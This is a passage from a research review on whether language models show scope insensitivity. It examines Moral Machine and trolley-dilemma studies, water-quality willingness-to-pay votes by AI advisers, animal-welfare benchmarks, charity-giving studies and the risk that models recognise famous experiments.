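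This check is useful because the fitted utilities can misorder obvious pairs. In the re-run of the original code, they sometimes ranked receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000. Mazeika attributed such swaps to noise and reported that comparing every pair mostly removed them. A similar swap between numbers of lives would look like a failed scope test, even if the model always chose the larger number when asked directly. The replication used a rank correlation to measure agreement, which depends only on order, so a logarithmic curve and a proportional one would both score 1.

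The replication also found a gap between the models' utilities and their behavior. This supports Järviniemi's caution about treating the exchange rates as predictions of what a model would do.

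## Rescue choices in crash and trolley dilemmas

In the forced choices between outcomes, a model could save one group without doing anything to the other. In crash and trolley dilemmas, saving some people means that others die, often through the chooser's own action. A model that responds to numbers should usually save five people over one, and should be more willing to cause a death when doing so saves more people.

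### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about self-driving cars in unavoidable crashes. In each scenario, people chose which of two groups would die. Researchers first gave such scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 (*Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models*, 2023). A year later, bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024).

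A program writes the scenarios by varying nine factors, including whether a group has more or fewer members and whether the car must swerve to spare it. The weight for numbers is the probability that a group survives when it is the larger one, minus the probability when it is the smaller one, averaged over the other factors. If the larger group survives with probability p, the smaller survives with probability 1 − p, so

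weight = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

In the original experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, the human weight was about 0.5, so people spared the larger group roughly 75% of the time. A model would score 1 if it always spared the larger group. It would score 0 if it never let the car swerve, because the larger group is as likely to be hit when the car stays on course as when it swerves.

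The weight shows whether a model favors the larger group, but not whether it responds to how much larger that group is. Suppose half the scenarios set two people against one and half set five against one. A model that saves the larger group 65% of the time in the first kind and always in the second averages 82.5%, the same as a model that saves the larger group 82.5% of the time in both. Both models have a weight of 0.65, but only the first responds to how many more people it can save.

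*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) extended the work to 75 model configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters. Most judged 10,000 scenarios, and those that reasoned at length judged 5,000. Takemoto combined the nine weights into a single measure of distance from the human weights. This distance fell by about 21% with each tenfold increase in model size, and size explained half of its variation (on logarithmic scales). Models that reasoned at length also had weights closer to the human ones, especially among smaller models.

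A model can be closer to people without responding more strongly to numbers. With a human weight of 0.5, a model with a weight of 0.9 is as far from people as one with 0.1, although it saves the larger group almost every time. The larger models might also have moved closer on other factors, such as the preference for people over pets. The scaling result is therefore evidence that larger models resemble people more in these dilemmas overall, but it is weak evidence about scope insensitivity.

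### Five lives against one, and five against four

Two trolley problems vary the difference in deaths more directly. In both, a trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it to another track, where it would kill one person in the first problem and four in the second. Both come from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online game that publishes its players' votes. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, report that 73% of 15.3 million votes favoured pulling the lever in the first problem, compared with 68% of 14.6 million in the second.

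The net gain fell from four lives to one, but support fell by only five percentage points. Little of that drop can be due to players leaving after the first problem. If all 680,000 missing votes had come from people who pulled the lever the first time, support would still have been about 72%.

The small change doesn't mean most players ignored the numbers. Someone who always saves the greater number will pull the lever both times, and someone who refuses to kill will refuse both times. Only a player who weighs the lives saved against the wrong of killing has a reason to switch. Players who follow the game's numbered order also answer the second problem right after the first, which may encourage consistency.

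Ding and colleagues gave the game's problems to 14 models from six developers, telling them to act as ethics experts and answer "without evasion". They report 15 sets of answers, with some models tested both with and without reasoning. In every set, the model pulled the lever in both problems. In the second problem, 68% of the game's players pulled it. If each model had pulled it with the same probability, all 15 sets would agree on pulling it about three times in a thousand. The models were therefore probably more willing than the players to kill four people to save five, though related models don't give fully independent answers.

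The table gives only one answer per model and problem, so it can't show whether the models were any less willing the second time. A model whose probability of pulling the lever fell from 99% to 80% would usually give the same two answers as one whose probability stayed at 99%. The paper also has errors that call for some caution. For example, the text puts public support for sacrificing oneself at 82%, but the table of votes puts it at 38%.

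### How far the wording changes the answer

GPT-4o was one of the models that pulled the lever in both problems. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026), it agreed to pull the lever in only 14 of 100 answers to one wording of the standard problem. Himmelreich repeated a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who had concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models were more utilitarian (more willing to cause harm for a greater total benefit) than GPT-4o.

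The original prompt told the model that it knew the Trolley Problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" The model could answer only with yes or no and the number of people who would die. Himmelreich tried three changes: reversing the order of "Yes or No", describing the scenario instead of naming it, and asking whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. He also tested the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. The table shows how often each model answered yes, excluding results for the reversed order.

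| Model | Trolley: original | Trolley: described | Trolley: permissible? | Footbridge: described | Footbridge: permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever 14% of the time and "no" 17% of the time. In the remaining 69% of answers, it either declined to answer or discussed the problem without choosing. Counting every answer except "yes" as opposition to pulling the lever would therefore greatly overstate how often the model opposed it.

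Himmelreich thinks the non-answers came from safety training triggered by the request for advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because the non-answers also disappeared when the prompt described the dilemma instead of naming it. By his account, that version changed only the opening of the prompt and kept the request for advice. Naming the dilemma must have contributed too, perhaps because the model recognised a famous test.

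Himmelreich also treats the rewordings as equivalent, but "should I?" and "is it permissible?" are different questions, because an act can be permissible without being what someone ought to do. GPT-4o-mini's answers on the footbridge dilemma, 0% and 92%, could reflect that distinction. But the model also said yes to the trolley problem when he reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so it may favour the word "yes".

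Results for the same prompt changed within days. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt in 30% of 1,000 responses. Nine days later, it answered yes in 14% of 100, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The model's version number was the same, so Himmelreich suspects a change in the safety filters or other software around it. A researcher who tested one victim in March and five in April could mistake such a change for an effect of the number of victims.

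### Two causes of one answer

In both of Himmelreich's dilemmas, the choice is between one death and five. When he described the scenarios in full, GPT-4o always pulled the lever and never pushed the person. The numbers were the same, so the model's response to numbers can't explain this difference. Its choice also depends on how willing it is to cause harm, and on what kind of harm.

A simple formula separates the two. Let P be the probability that the model acts, S the number of people it would save and K the number it would kill. Then suppose that

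ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + k × ln(S / K).

The left-hand side is the log odds of acting, which is zero when the model acts half the time. If S and K are equal, the last term is zero, so b measures how readily the model acts when acting saves as many lives as are lost. The slope k measures how strongly the model responds to the ratio of lives saved to lives lost.

Responses to a single dilemma can't determine both b and k. Suppose a model pulls the lever half the time when doing so kills one person to save five. It may be answering at random, with b and k both zero. Or it may have a strong reluctance to kill (b = −3.2) offset by a strong response to numbers (k = 2), since 2 × ln(5) is about 3.2. If pulling the lever killed one person to save ten, the random model would still pull it half the time, but the other would pull it about 80% of the time.

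The word "utilitarian" has the same problem in these studies. Himmelreich notes research on people in which support for sacrificing one person to save several was sometimes associated with self-centred attitudes rather than impartial concern for everyone's good. Someone who pushes a stranger off a bridge to save five people may care strongly about the five or may only object weakly to killing.

Researchers can estimate b and k separately by testing several ratios of people saved to people killed, including some in which acting kills more people than it saves. If acting would kill ten people to save one, concern for numbers and reluctance to kill both favour doing nothing. A model that acts in this case is making an error on either view, unless it has another reason, such as saving itself.

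### Seven ratios, in words and in pictures

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used seven ratios of lives saved to lives sacrificed: 1:10, 1:5, 1:2, 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. It tested six models that accept both text and images: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, LLaMA 3.2 90B, LLaVA 1.6 34B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Qwen3-VL 32B.

The experiment used nine dilemmas. In one, the model is driving a car with faulty brakes towards six people and can turn it towards three others. In another, it decides whether to adopt a policy against an environmental hazard that might also kill people. Each dilemma had eight versions, which varied whether the model would cause the harm directly, whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and whether the model would benefit. The characters were otherwise neutral. Several random layouts of each case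 brought the total to 2,105 samples.

Each sample had three forms:

- In text mode, the model read a short description.
- In image mode, it saw a picture in the style of a simple video game, with the description printed in it.
- In caption mode, it first described the picture and copied out the printed words, then made its choice from that text.

In all three, the model had to answer only yes or no, at temperature 0. "Yes" always meant acting.

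In text mode, most models acted more often as the ratio of people saved to people killed rose, following an S-shaped curve. LLaMA 3.2 90B acted in about 10% of cases when acting would kill ten people for each one saved, and in about 60% when it would save ten for each one killed. Results in caption mode were similar. In image mode, the same model acted in 30% to 35% of cases at every ratio.

Applied to the text results, the formula gives b = −0.90 and k = 0.57, so the model would act in 29% of cases at 1:1 and would need to save about five people for each one killed before it acted half the time. In image mode, even a steady rise from 30% to 35% would give a k of only 0.05, with the model acting in 32% of cases at 1:1. The picture therefore barely changed how often the model would act at 1:1, but it reduced the model's response to numbers by at least nine tenths.

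LLaVA changed in the opposite way, acting in about 10% of cases in text mode and nearly 100% in image mode. The ratio made little difference in either mode, so the change was in its willingness to act, or at least to say yes, rather than in its response to numbers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the picture "bypasses safety alignment entirely", but they had chosen LLaVA as a model with little safety training, so there was little to bypass.

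LLaVA's result could reflect a tendency to say yes to pictures rather than a moral judgement. The experiment can't rule this out because the model was never asked whether it would refrain from acting, so "no" never meant acting. The same control would matter for GPT-4o-mini, given its answers when Himmelreich reversed "yes" and "no". Still, killing ten people to save one is wrong on almost any impartial view, so a system that nearly always agrees to it would be unsafe whatever the cause.

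Among the other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL 8B responded to the ratio in text but much less in pictures. The larger Qwen model was more consistent across the three forms, and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded about as strongly in image mode as in text. Images therefore don't inevitably reduce sensitivity to the ratio. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Failure to read the printed description is an unlikely explanation, because every model reproduced at least 95% of it when asked to copy it in this part of the study. But copying a number on request doesn't show that the model uses it when making a decision. In caption mode, writing out the same information first usually made the models respond to the numbers again, which suggests that they often don't use the numbers otherwise. Developers of robots or vehicles could add that step as a precaution.

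Yang and colleagues explain the results with the same theory of fast and slow thinking that Raiyan used, arguing that pictures trigger fast thinking. But the models also gave one-word answers to the text questions, so the experiment offers no direct evidence that they deliberated in text mode. A simpler possibility is that these models learned to make such trade-offs mostly from text, and that the skill carried over poorly to images.

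Another experiment on the trolley problem varied the kinds of people as well as their numbers, and estimated how much each influenced the answers. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the share of influence due to number fell from about 22% in caption mode to under 5% in image mode. These shares add up to 100%, so a growing influence from the characters' appearance would reduce number's share even if the response to number stayed the same. The flatter curves in the first experiment are better evidence of a real loss of sensitivity to number.

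The design has two limits as a test of scope insensitivity. First, it varied ratios rather than totals. The analysis treats sacrificing one person to save two the same as sacrificing two to save four, although the net gain is twice as large in the second case. A model could respond well to these ratios and still give no extra weight to a disaster a hundred times larger. Second, only five of the nine dilemmas covered all seven ratios, so the mix of stories changed along the curve, which may explain some of the rise in text mode. The comparison between text and images is more reliable because both used the same mix.

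### Rescue without a lever

Dilemmas that don't require harming one person to save others are a cleaner test of whether the number of lives at stake affects a model's choice. Suppose a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five before they drown. Neither rescue requires harming anyone, so an aversion to causing harm can't explain a preference for saving the single swimmer.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design. The prompt stated that a self-driving car with failed brakes was about to cause one of two groups to die, and asked "Who should the self-driving car save?" The car had no default course, so neither choice counted as intervening. In 320 of the 640 scenarios, the choice was between saving one person and saving two or five.

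Models saved the larger group in 79% of these cases on average when they reasoned before choosing, and in 64% when they chose first and explained afterwards. Picking at random would give 50%, and so would always choosing the first option, because the scenarios appeared in both orders. Samway and colleagues found that models whose choices changed with the order tended to save the larger group less often, so some of the apparent indifference to numbers is probably a preference for an option's position or letter.

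Models trained to reason did better than their closest ordinary counterparts in all six comparisons, four of which appear here.

| Ordinary model | Saved larger group | Reasoning model | Saved larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | R1 Llama 8B | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | R1 Llama 70B | 99% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 95% | Qwen 3 32B with reasoning on | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | DeepSeek R1 | 96% |

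The ordinary models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the gap isn't just the effect of asking for reasoning. The pattern is more consistent here than in Raiyan's donation experiments, where results for reasoning models were mixed.

Further training on preferences between answers had a smaller effect. Samway and colleagues compared 16 models with their versions from just before this training, and the share of choices that saved the larger group fell in only one model, by two percentage points. This training might still make a model more responsive to a sad story, as Raiyan proposes.

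A score below 100% doesn't always reflect a mistake, because the groups could also contain different kinds of people. Some scenarios set one doctor against five criminals, and a model might save the doctor because the doctor could save others. The published scores also combine two-against-one and five-against-one scenarios, so they can't show whether models saved the larger group more often when it had five people instead of two.

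Samway and colleagues described people only by labels such as "a boy" or "a doctor". With a small change, their design could test the identifiable victim effect. One version would offer a choice between saving an unnamed girl and saving some number of other unnamed children, all with the same chance of survival. The other version would differ only in giving the girl a name and a story. Any rise in the share of answers that save her would be the effect of identifying her.

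The researcher could then increase the group from one child to two, five and ten. If a model saved the named girl over two children but not over five, her name and story would count for more than one extra life in its choices but fewer than four. This result would be firmer than a gap of 27 cents on a five-dollar scale, or than Raiyan's split between Rokia and a general fund.

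## Advice on what a benefit is worth and where to give

In the rescue dilemmas, models chose between people's lives. Advising someone on how to spend money, such as whether a public programme is worth its cost, is a more ordinary task. Alexander and Kling tested this kind of advice in autumn 2026 by giving six models a survey about water quality. The survey includes real scope tests because some of its policies contain others.

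### A vote on cleaner rivers

Vossler and colleagues gave the survey to households in the basins of the upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee rivers and published it in 2023. The survey uses a scale of water quality from Level 1 (natural) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). Respondents vote on policies that would improve the water in return for an annual household tax for five years.

Alexander and Kling combined three improvements with three places to make nine scenarios. The improvements were:

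- One level: every area gets one level better.
- Minimum Level 3: every area in worse condition than Level 3 rises to Level 3.
- Minimum Level 2: every area in worse condition than Level 2 rises to Level 2.

Level 2 is cleaner than Level 3, so the minimum Level 2 policy provides all the benefits of the minimum Level 3 policy, and more. The places were the household's own watershed (the land that drains into its local river), a watershed of the same size elsewhere, and the whole study region, which includes the household's home and is about 25 times larger than either watershed.

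In each prompt, the model advised a four-person household with an income of $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. It could reason freely but had to end with a yes or no vote. Each scenario had ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000 a year, and the model voted ten times at each level, for a total of 9 × 3 × 10 × 10 = 2,700 votes per model. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic.

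A single vote doesn't give an amount, so Alexander and Kling took a model's willingness to pay to be the first tax at which fewer than half its votes were yes. If a model voted yes ten times at $500, seven times at $1,000 and three times at $1,500, its willingness to pay would be $1,500. If at least half the votes were still yes at $3,000, the method shows only that willingness to pay is above $3,000. When that happened on both sides of a comparison, they did not score it.

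They also fitted a smooth curve to the votes,

P(yes at tax t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βt))),

where β measures how quickly support falls as the tax rises. The probability is one half when α − βt is zero, so this second estimate of willingness to pay is α/β. It can fall between the ten tax levels, which makes it finer than the first.

### Why an adviser's failure is an error

Alexander and Kling hold an adviser to a stricter standard than a survey respondent, because a respondent's odd preferences are still the respondent's own, while an adviser has to work out what serves the household. If a household would gain from a policy at some price, it would also gain from a policy that delivers strictly more at the same price.

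This argument's main strength is that it doesn't depend on how much the household cares about rivers. But it assumes that the larger policy would work as described and that the household doesn't object to the extra improvement. It also rules out only valuing the larger good less than the smaller one, so an adviser who values both equally passes.

### Which models passed

Some models voted yes so often that their votes gave no sign of whether they valued one policy above another. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, which concerned the two watersheds and a household with an income of $75,000. It therefore recommended a tax of $3,000 a year, or $15,000 over five years, for any of the improvements. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at $3,000.

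These two models probably did not value clean water so highly. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked for the highest tax that a household with an income of $100,000 should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 and GPT-4o mini's from $400 to $1,200. Both models later voted for a tax well above these limits on behalf of a poorer household. A general tendency to answer "Yes" would explain this. Alexander and Kling plan to test for it by swapping the order of the options, which always put "No" first.

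Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price when voting on the distant watershed but voted yes at almost any price for the household's own. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra showed a clear fall in support throughout as the price rose. Across all six watershed scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes at $3,000, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time.

The scope test on the improvements produced one failure. At the lowest income, Haiku valued minimum Level 2 below minimum Level 3, but the difference could be due to chance. This is a good result, though it comes only from comparisons in which at least one of the two policies had a measurable value.

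The test on places was harder. Cleaning up the whole region includes cleaning up the household's own watershed, so it should be worth at least as much. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave the region a lower value than the watershed in five of their eight scored comparisons, while Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that could be scored. The clearest failure was Sonnet 4.5's advice about minimum Level 3 to a household with an income of $35,000. Its fitted values were $1,620 for the home watershed and $919 for the region, so at a tax of $1,200 it would usually recommend cleaning up the home watershed alone but reject cleaning up the whole region to the same level. GPT-4o's failures were small enough to be due to chance.

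The two rounds ran a week apart, and the model names used for Sonnet 5 and Terra had no dates, so Anthropic or OpenAI could have changed the models in between. The comparisons at $35,000 avoid this problem because both sides ran on the same day, and both models passed all of those too.

### Larger regions at similar prices

A model can pass a scope test even if its answers hardly change with the size of the benefit. The table gives the fitted values, in dollars per year, at an income of $75,000, along with the average values from the human survey.

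| Adviser or respondents | Improvement | Distant watershed | Home watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One level | $462 | $1,155 | $1,463 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Minimum Level 3 | $485 | $1,220 | $1,058 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Minimum Level 2 | $651 | $1,808 | $1,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | One level | $925 | $1,623 | $2,066 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Minimum Level 3 | $541 | $1,184 | $1,747 |
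| GPT-5.6 Terra | Minimum Level 2 | $801 | above $3,000 | above $3,000 |
| People | One level | $165 | $316 | $300 |
| People | Minimum Level 3 | $95 | $217 | $207 |
| People | Minimum Level 2 | $225 | $492 | $463 |

For minimum Level 2, Sonnet 5 valued the region at $1,753, less than the $1,808 it gave for the home watershed. This difference could easily be due to chance, and so could the larger reversal for minimum Level 3. Sonnet 5 still passed the official scoring, which requires only that the region not be valued below the watershed and is too coarse to register small differences.

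Given the standard errors, the region could be worth at most about $250 (14%) more than the home watershed for minimum Level 2, although it is about 25 times larger. Terra's increase for minimum Level 3 is the biggest in the table, at 48%. If the home watershed counts as one unit, even the logarithmic curve in the earlier table of shapes would make the region worth 2.4 times as much as the home watershed.

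Nobody should expect full proportionality, because 25 times $1,808 is $45,200 a year, or 60% of the household's income. A family may also care much more about the river it swims in than about one 300 miles away. The survey includes a distant watershed of the same size, which allows a rough check on how much of the weak response to scope comes from distance. Sonnet 5 valued cleaning the distant watershed to minimum Level 2 at $651, or 36% of its value for the home watershed.

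So distance greatly reduces the value, but not to zero. The separate values of the home watershed and one distant watershed add up to $2,459, and the region contains the equivalent of 24 distant watersheds. Yet Sonnet 5 valued the whole region at about $700 less than that sum. This comparison is close to the adding-up test that Peter Diamond proposed for surveys of people. A strict version would have the model value the distant watershed once the home one is already clean. That value might be below $651, but distance alone can't explain why it would be close to zero.

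Alexander and Kling mention the simpler possibility that a model applies a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. Such a rule would fit the flat values well, because the home watershed and the region both include the household's home, so neither would get the discount and the size of the area wouldn't matter. But the rule doesn't fully explain the values, which also depended on the improvement. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, they rose at least as fast as income and sometimes more than twice as fast, whereas a fixed share would rise in proportion to income.

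People were just as insensitive to area. Their average value for the region was about 5% below the value for their own watershed in all three cases, a gap small enough to be chance. The human comparison is approximate because respondents' own watersheds varied in size. People responded more than Sonnet 5 did to water quality. In every place, they valued minimum Level 2 at more than twice as much as minimum Level 3, while Sonnet 5 valued it at 1.3 to 1.7 times as much. The newest models differed most from people in how high their values were overall. On average, Sonnet 5's values were about four times as high as people's, and Terra's were about six times as high.

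This survey is about clean water, not lives. A household can reasonably get little benefit from a river it will never see, but that is a poor reason to ignore the thousandth person a programme would save. A model that responds weakly to the size of a watershed might therefore still respond strongly to a death toll. A similar vote could test this by offering policies that prevent 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths for the same tax, but no one seems to have run one on models. Other research on models' willingness to pay concerns private purchases. For example, *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) derives willingness to pay from the choices models make as travel assistants and compares the results with human values.

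### Scope sensitivity as a grade

Two public benchmarks score "scope sensitivity" among other qualities, and both deal with living or possibly sentient beings. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) introduced ANIMA, which has 26 questions about situations that affect animals, such as farming and wildlife management. A second model grades each answer as pass or fail on up to 13 criteria. To pass on scope sensitivity, an answer must give more weight to serious harms than to slight ones, and more weight to a harm when it affects a larger number of animals.

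In results published with Inspect Evals' *ANIMA*, the version in a public collection of tests for AI models, four small or fast models scored between 0.41 and 0.64 on this criterion. Their overall averages were higher, from 0.64 to 0.78. (The scoring instructions there describe a grade of 1 as a failure, but this is probably a slip, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh define it as a pass.)

A sister benchmark, MORU, covers alien organisms, digital minds and vulnerable people. Its criterion is easier to meet because it only requires recognising that harming more beings is worse than harming fewer and that severe harm is worse than minor harm. Five models scored from 0.70 to 0.83 in Inspect Evals' *MORU* results. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.44 on ANIMA and 0.70 on MORU, but the different questions and wording could easily account for the gap.

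These grades measure whether an answer discusses scale properly, not whether the model's advice would change with the number of animals. A model could write that the number of hens affected is important, make the same recommendation for 1,000 hens as for a million, and probably still pass. Another model might fail because it answered a question about two fish without mentioning numbers. Each criterion also combines number and severity, so a low score doesn't show which one the answer neglected.

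There are also doubts about the grading. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the judging model's grades against those of human experts. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark (ANIMA)* tested the overall score by telling one model, Qwen3-32B, to play either an opponent of all discrimination against animals or a strict follower of Descartes, who thought animals were machines without minds. The scores were in a sensible order but ranged only from about 0.56 to 0.84. Most of the scale went unused, and a model playing someone who denies that animals can suffer still earned more than half the marks. The review did not examine the scope criterion separately.

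Some of ANIMA's questions contain blanks that a program fills with different species or actions. The program could instead fill a blank with different numbers, which would directly test whether a model's recommendation changes with scale.

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) varies the number of animals in choices between saving them and saving one human. The models chose the human over several animals more often than people did. This shows how heavily the models weigh a human against an animal, but little about their sensitivity to scope. A model that saves the human however many animals would die might still prefer saving 100 dogs to saving ten.

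### Where models would send the money

When asked a general question about where to give, leading models often recommend charities based on how much good each dollar does. *The AIs seem like EAs*, an informal test from May 2026, asked ten setups of seven models, "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" Eight setups ranked global health first, and only three mentioned animal welfare. Five said they would follow the principles of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time and money, with or without naming it.

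This advice comes close to the best-use standard, under which each dollar goes where it helps most. It contrasts with the donation experiments, in which models often gave more to a named child than to famine victims. But the models in Raiyan's experiments mostly played study participants and had only one or two appeals to choose from. When models choose a cause freely, they draw on different writing. One reader of the informal test suggested that much of the online writing about giving in general comes from people near the movement, and the models may be repeating what those people wrote.

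The same reader tried a more personal question, from a parent whose trip to hospital with a son had made them think about families with fewer options. In a couple of attempts, Google's Gemini offered nothing like the movement's ideas. The story of a single child may have pulled the advice towards local or similar cases, but the topic of hospitals and parents could also explain it. Telling these apart would take a controlled comparison, in which the same request for advice follows either the story or a plain statement of how many children lack care.

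How models divide a fixed sum between people depends on whether those people's situations differ. In *FairFund-Bench*, 14 models split $10,000 among two, four or five people who had asked for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the requests were identical except for names that suggested the applicants' race, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the applicants' situations also differed, it split the money equally only 2% of the time.

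An equal split is fair when each request would help one person. If one request would help one person and another would help eight with the same needs, an equal split would be a form of scope insensitivity, because each of the eight would get an eighth as much. *FairFund-Bench* doesn't vary the number of people a request would help, so it can't show whether models would make this mistake. Adding children to some of the households would be an easy way to test for it.

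Models can also influence giving without recommending anything. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people discuss in groups of three how to divide real money between charities, $7,200 in all. A model facilitated most of the discussions. Facilitation did not increase agreement within the groups, but it shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, according to an exploratory analysis. The charities differed in cause, and the study did not systematically vary how many people they helped, so it doesn't show whether a facilitator would favour a charity that helps fewer people but has a more vivid appeal.

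These studies of giving provide evidence about which causes models favour and who they judge to deserve help. They provide no evidence about scope insensitivity, because none of them varies the number of people that a donation, request or charity would help.

### Appeals that models write

Charities also use models to write appeals, which are meant to persuade donors, not to decide where money should go. A model may tell one child's story in an appeal because fundraising letters usually do. In Sadab and colleagues' negotiation games, models often named an individual even when they were raising money for a group. A human fundraiser might do the same and still spend the money wherever it saved the most lives.

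To distinguish a preference for helping a single victim from a fundraising convention, a researcher could tell a model that a clinic can spend its last $8,000 on treating one child or eight others who are just as ill. One prompt would ask for a letter to donors, and another would ask how the clinic should spend the money. A model that featured the single child in the letter but recommended treating the eight would be following the convention. If it also recommended treating the single child, it would have the preference.

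Research on whether model-written appeals raise more money offers little evidence about stories. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared short social media posts by GPT-4.5 with posts by people, all for cancer charities. Participants in the United States saw six posts and could share a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it.

| Human writers | Participants | Share of bonus per GPT-4.5 post | Share of bonus per human post |
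|---|---|---|---|
| Students trained in behavioural science | 658 | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Members of the public, with prizes for the best posts | 642 | 13.3% | 10.5% |

GPT-4.5 did better both times, though by less than a third of a cent per post. Its posts used more moral and positive language, longer words and a more formal style. The 280-character limit left little room for a life story. Caffier and colleagues did not count how often either kind of writer described a particular patient, so the small advantage could come from more polished writing alone.

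Other results are mixed. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, reviewed experiments in politics, health, charitable giving and other areas, and found that models often persuade people as well as or better than human writers. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), people wrote charity advertisements with a model's help, but this made no meaningful difference to donations. The advertisements did not seem to raise much money, whoever wrote them.

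A conversation may work better than a post because the model can respond to what a donor cares about. White, Allen and colleagues, in *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, tried using such conversations to increase giving to charities that achieve a lot per dollar. Caffier and colleagues report that donations were higher after these conversations than after impersonal ones about an unrelated topic. That comparison can't separate the effect of personal tailoring from the effect of simply talking about charity.

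## Whether models recognise the experiments

Textbooks, essays and websites have retold Rokia's story, the bird survey and the trolley problem many times, usually with the results and a lesson about how people ought to have answered. Language models learn from such text, so a model given a prompt about Rokia may already have been trained on accounts of how people responded to her and why psychologists thought those responses were wrong. Researchers call it contamination when a test's materials or results appear in a model's training text.

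Raiyan's prompts do little to prevent models from recognising the experiments. Many of them keep Rokia's name, age and country along with the $5 budget, and most tell the model that it is in a behavioural economics study. Paraphrasing the prompts doesn't disguise a famous story. The models could also define the effect when asked about it by name.

Training text can influence a model without contaminating the experiment. A model that learned from charities' letters to favour a single child would probably do so in new cases too, and researchers want to detect that kind of preference. A model that has learned only how people answered the Rokia experiment may behave quite differently when asked to review real grant applications.

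### Two opposite distortions

A model that recognises an experiment may reproduce the human result reported in its training data, especially if the prompt tells it to answer as a person would. It may instead give the answer that its training data describes as correct. Either habit can produce any result, though one might expect the first to favour the named child and the second to remove or reverse that preference.

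| Result | If the model copies published behaviour | If the model gives a recommended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Named child gets more | People in the original study gave Rokia $2.83 and the statistical victims $1.17 | Give where the money has a clear use, which only Rokia's appeal describes |
| No difference | In the replication with hypothetical money, the choice of appeal made no difference | Treat every life as equally valuable |
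| Named child gets less | Readers of a letter to one child with cancer offered less than readers of a description of the hospital's work | Give more where more people are in need |

The size of the gap doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose that a share r of a model's answers copy a human gap R, a share c follow a recommendation that produces a gap C, and the rest show the gap T that the model would produce if it had never read about the experiment. Then

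observed gap = r × R + c × C + (1 − r − c) × T.

Suppose R is the original $1.66 in Rokia's favour and C is $1 in favour of the statistical victims. If 25% of the answers copy people and 15% follow the recommendation, a model with no preference of its own (T = 0) produces a gap of about 27 cents, the same as Raiyan's headline figure. If the shares are 40% and 20%, a model that would otherwise favour the statistical victims by 49 cents produces the same gap.

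The bird survey and the trolley problem are both weaker tests if a model's training data includes discussions of them. A model that values 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds almost equally may be repeating the published result, and one that values the larger number more highly may have been trained on descriptions of scope tests. Agreement with human averages also doesn't show that a model reached its answers as people do. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) reports that models broadly matched selected patterns in people's judgements of character, but judged the same behaviour to be more prosocial and less hostile than people did.

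### Changing the story

A researcher can reword a famous story without changing its meaning, which should leave the answers the same, or change the meaning while keeping most of the wording, which should change the answers.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* took the second approach with 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies. In one, a man cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him"; the reworded version says "to shave him" instead. A sample of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Their average rating for the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48 with the rewording, while GPT-4o-mini's moved only from −3.90 to −3.82.

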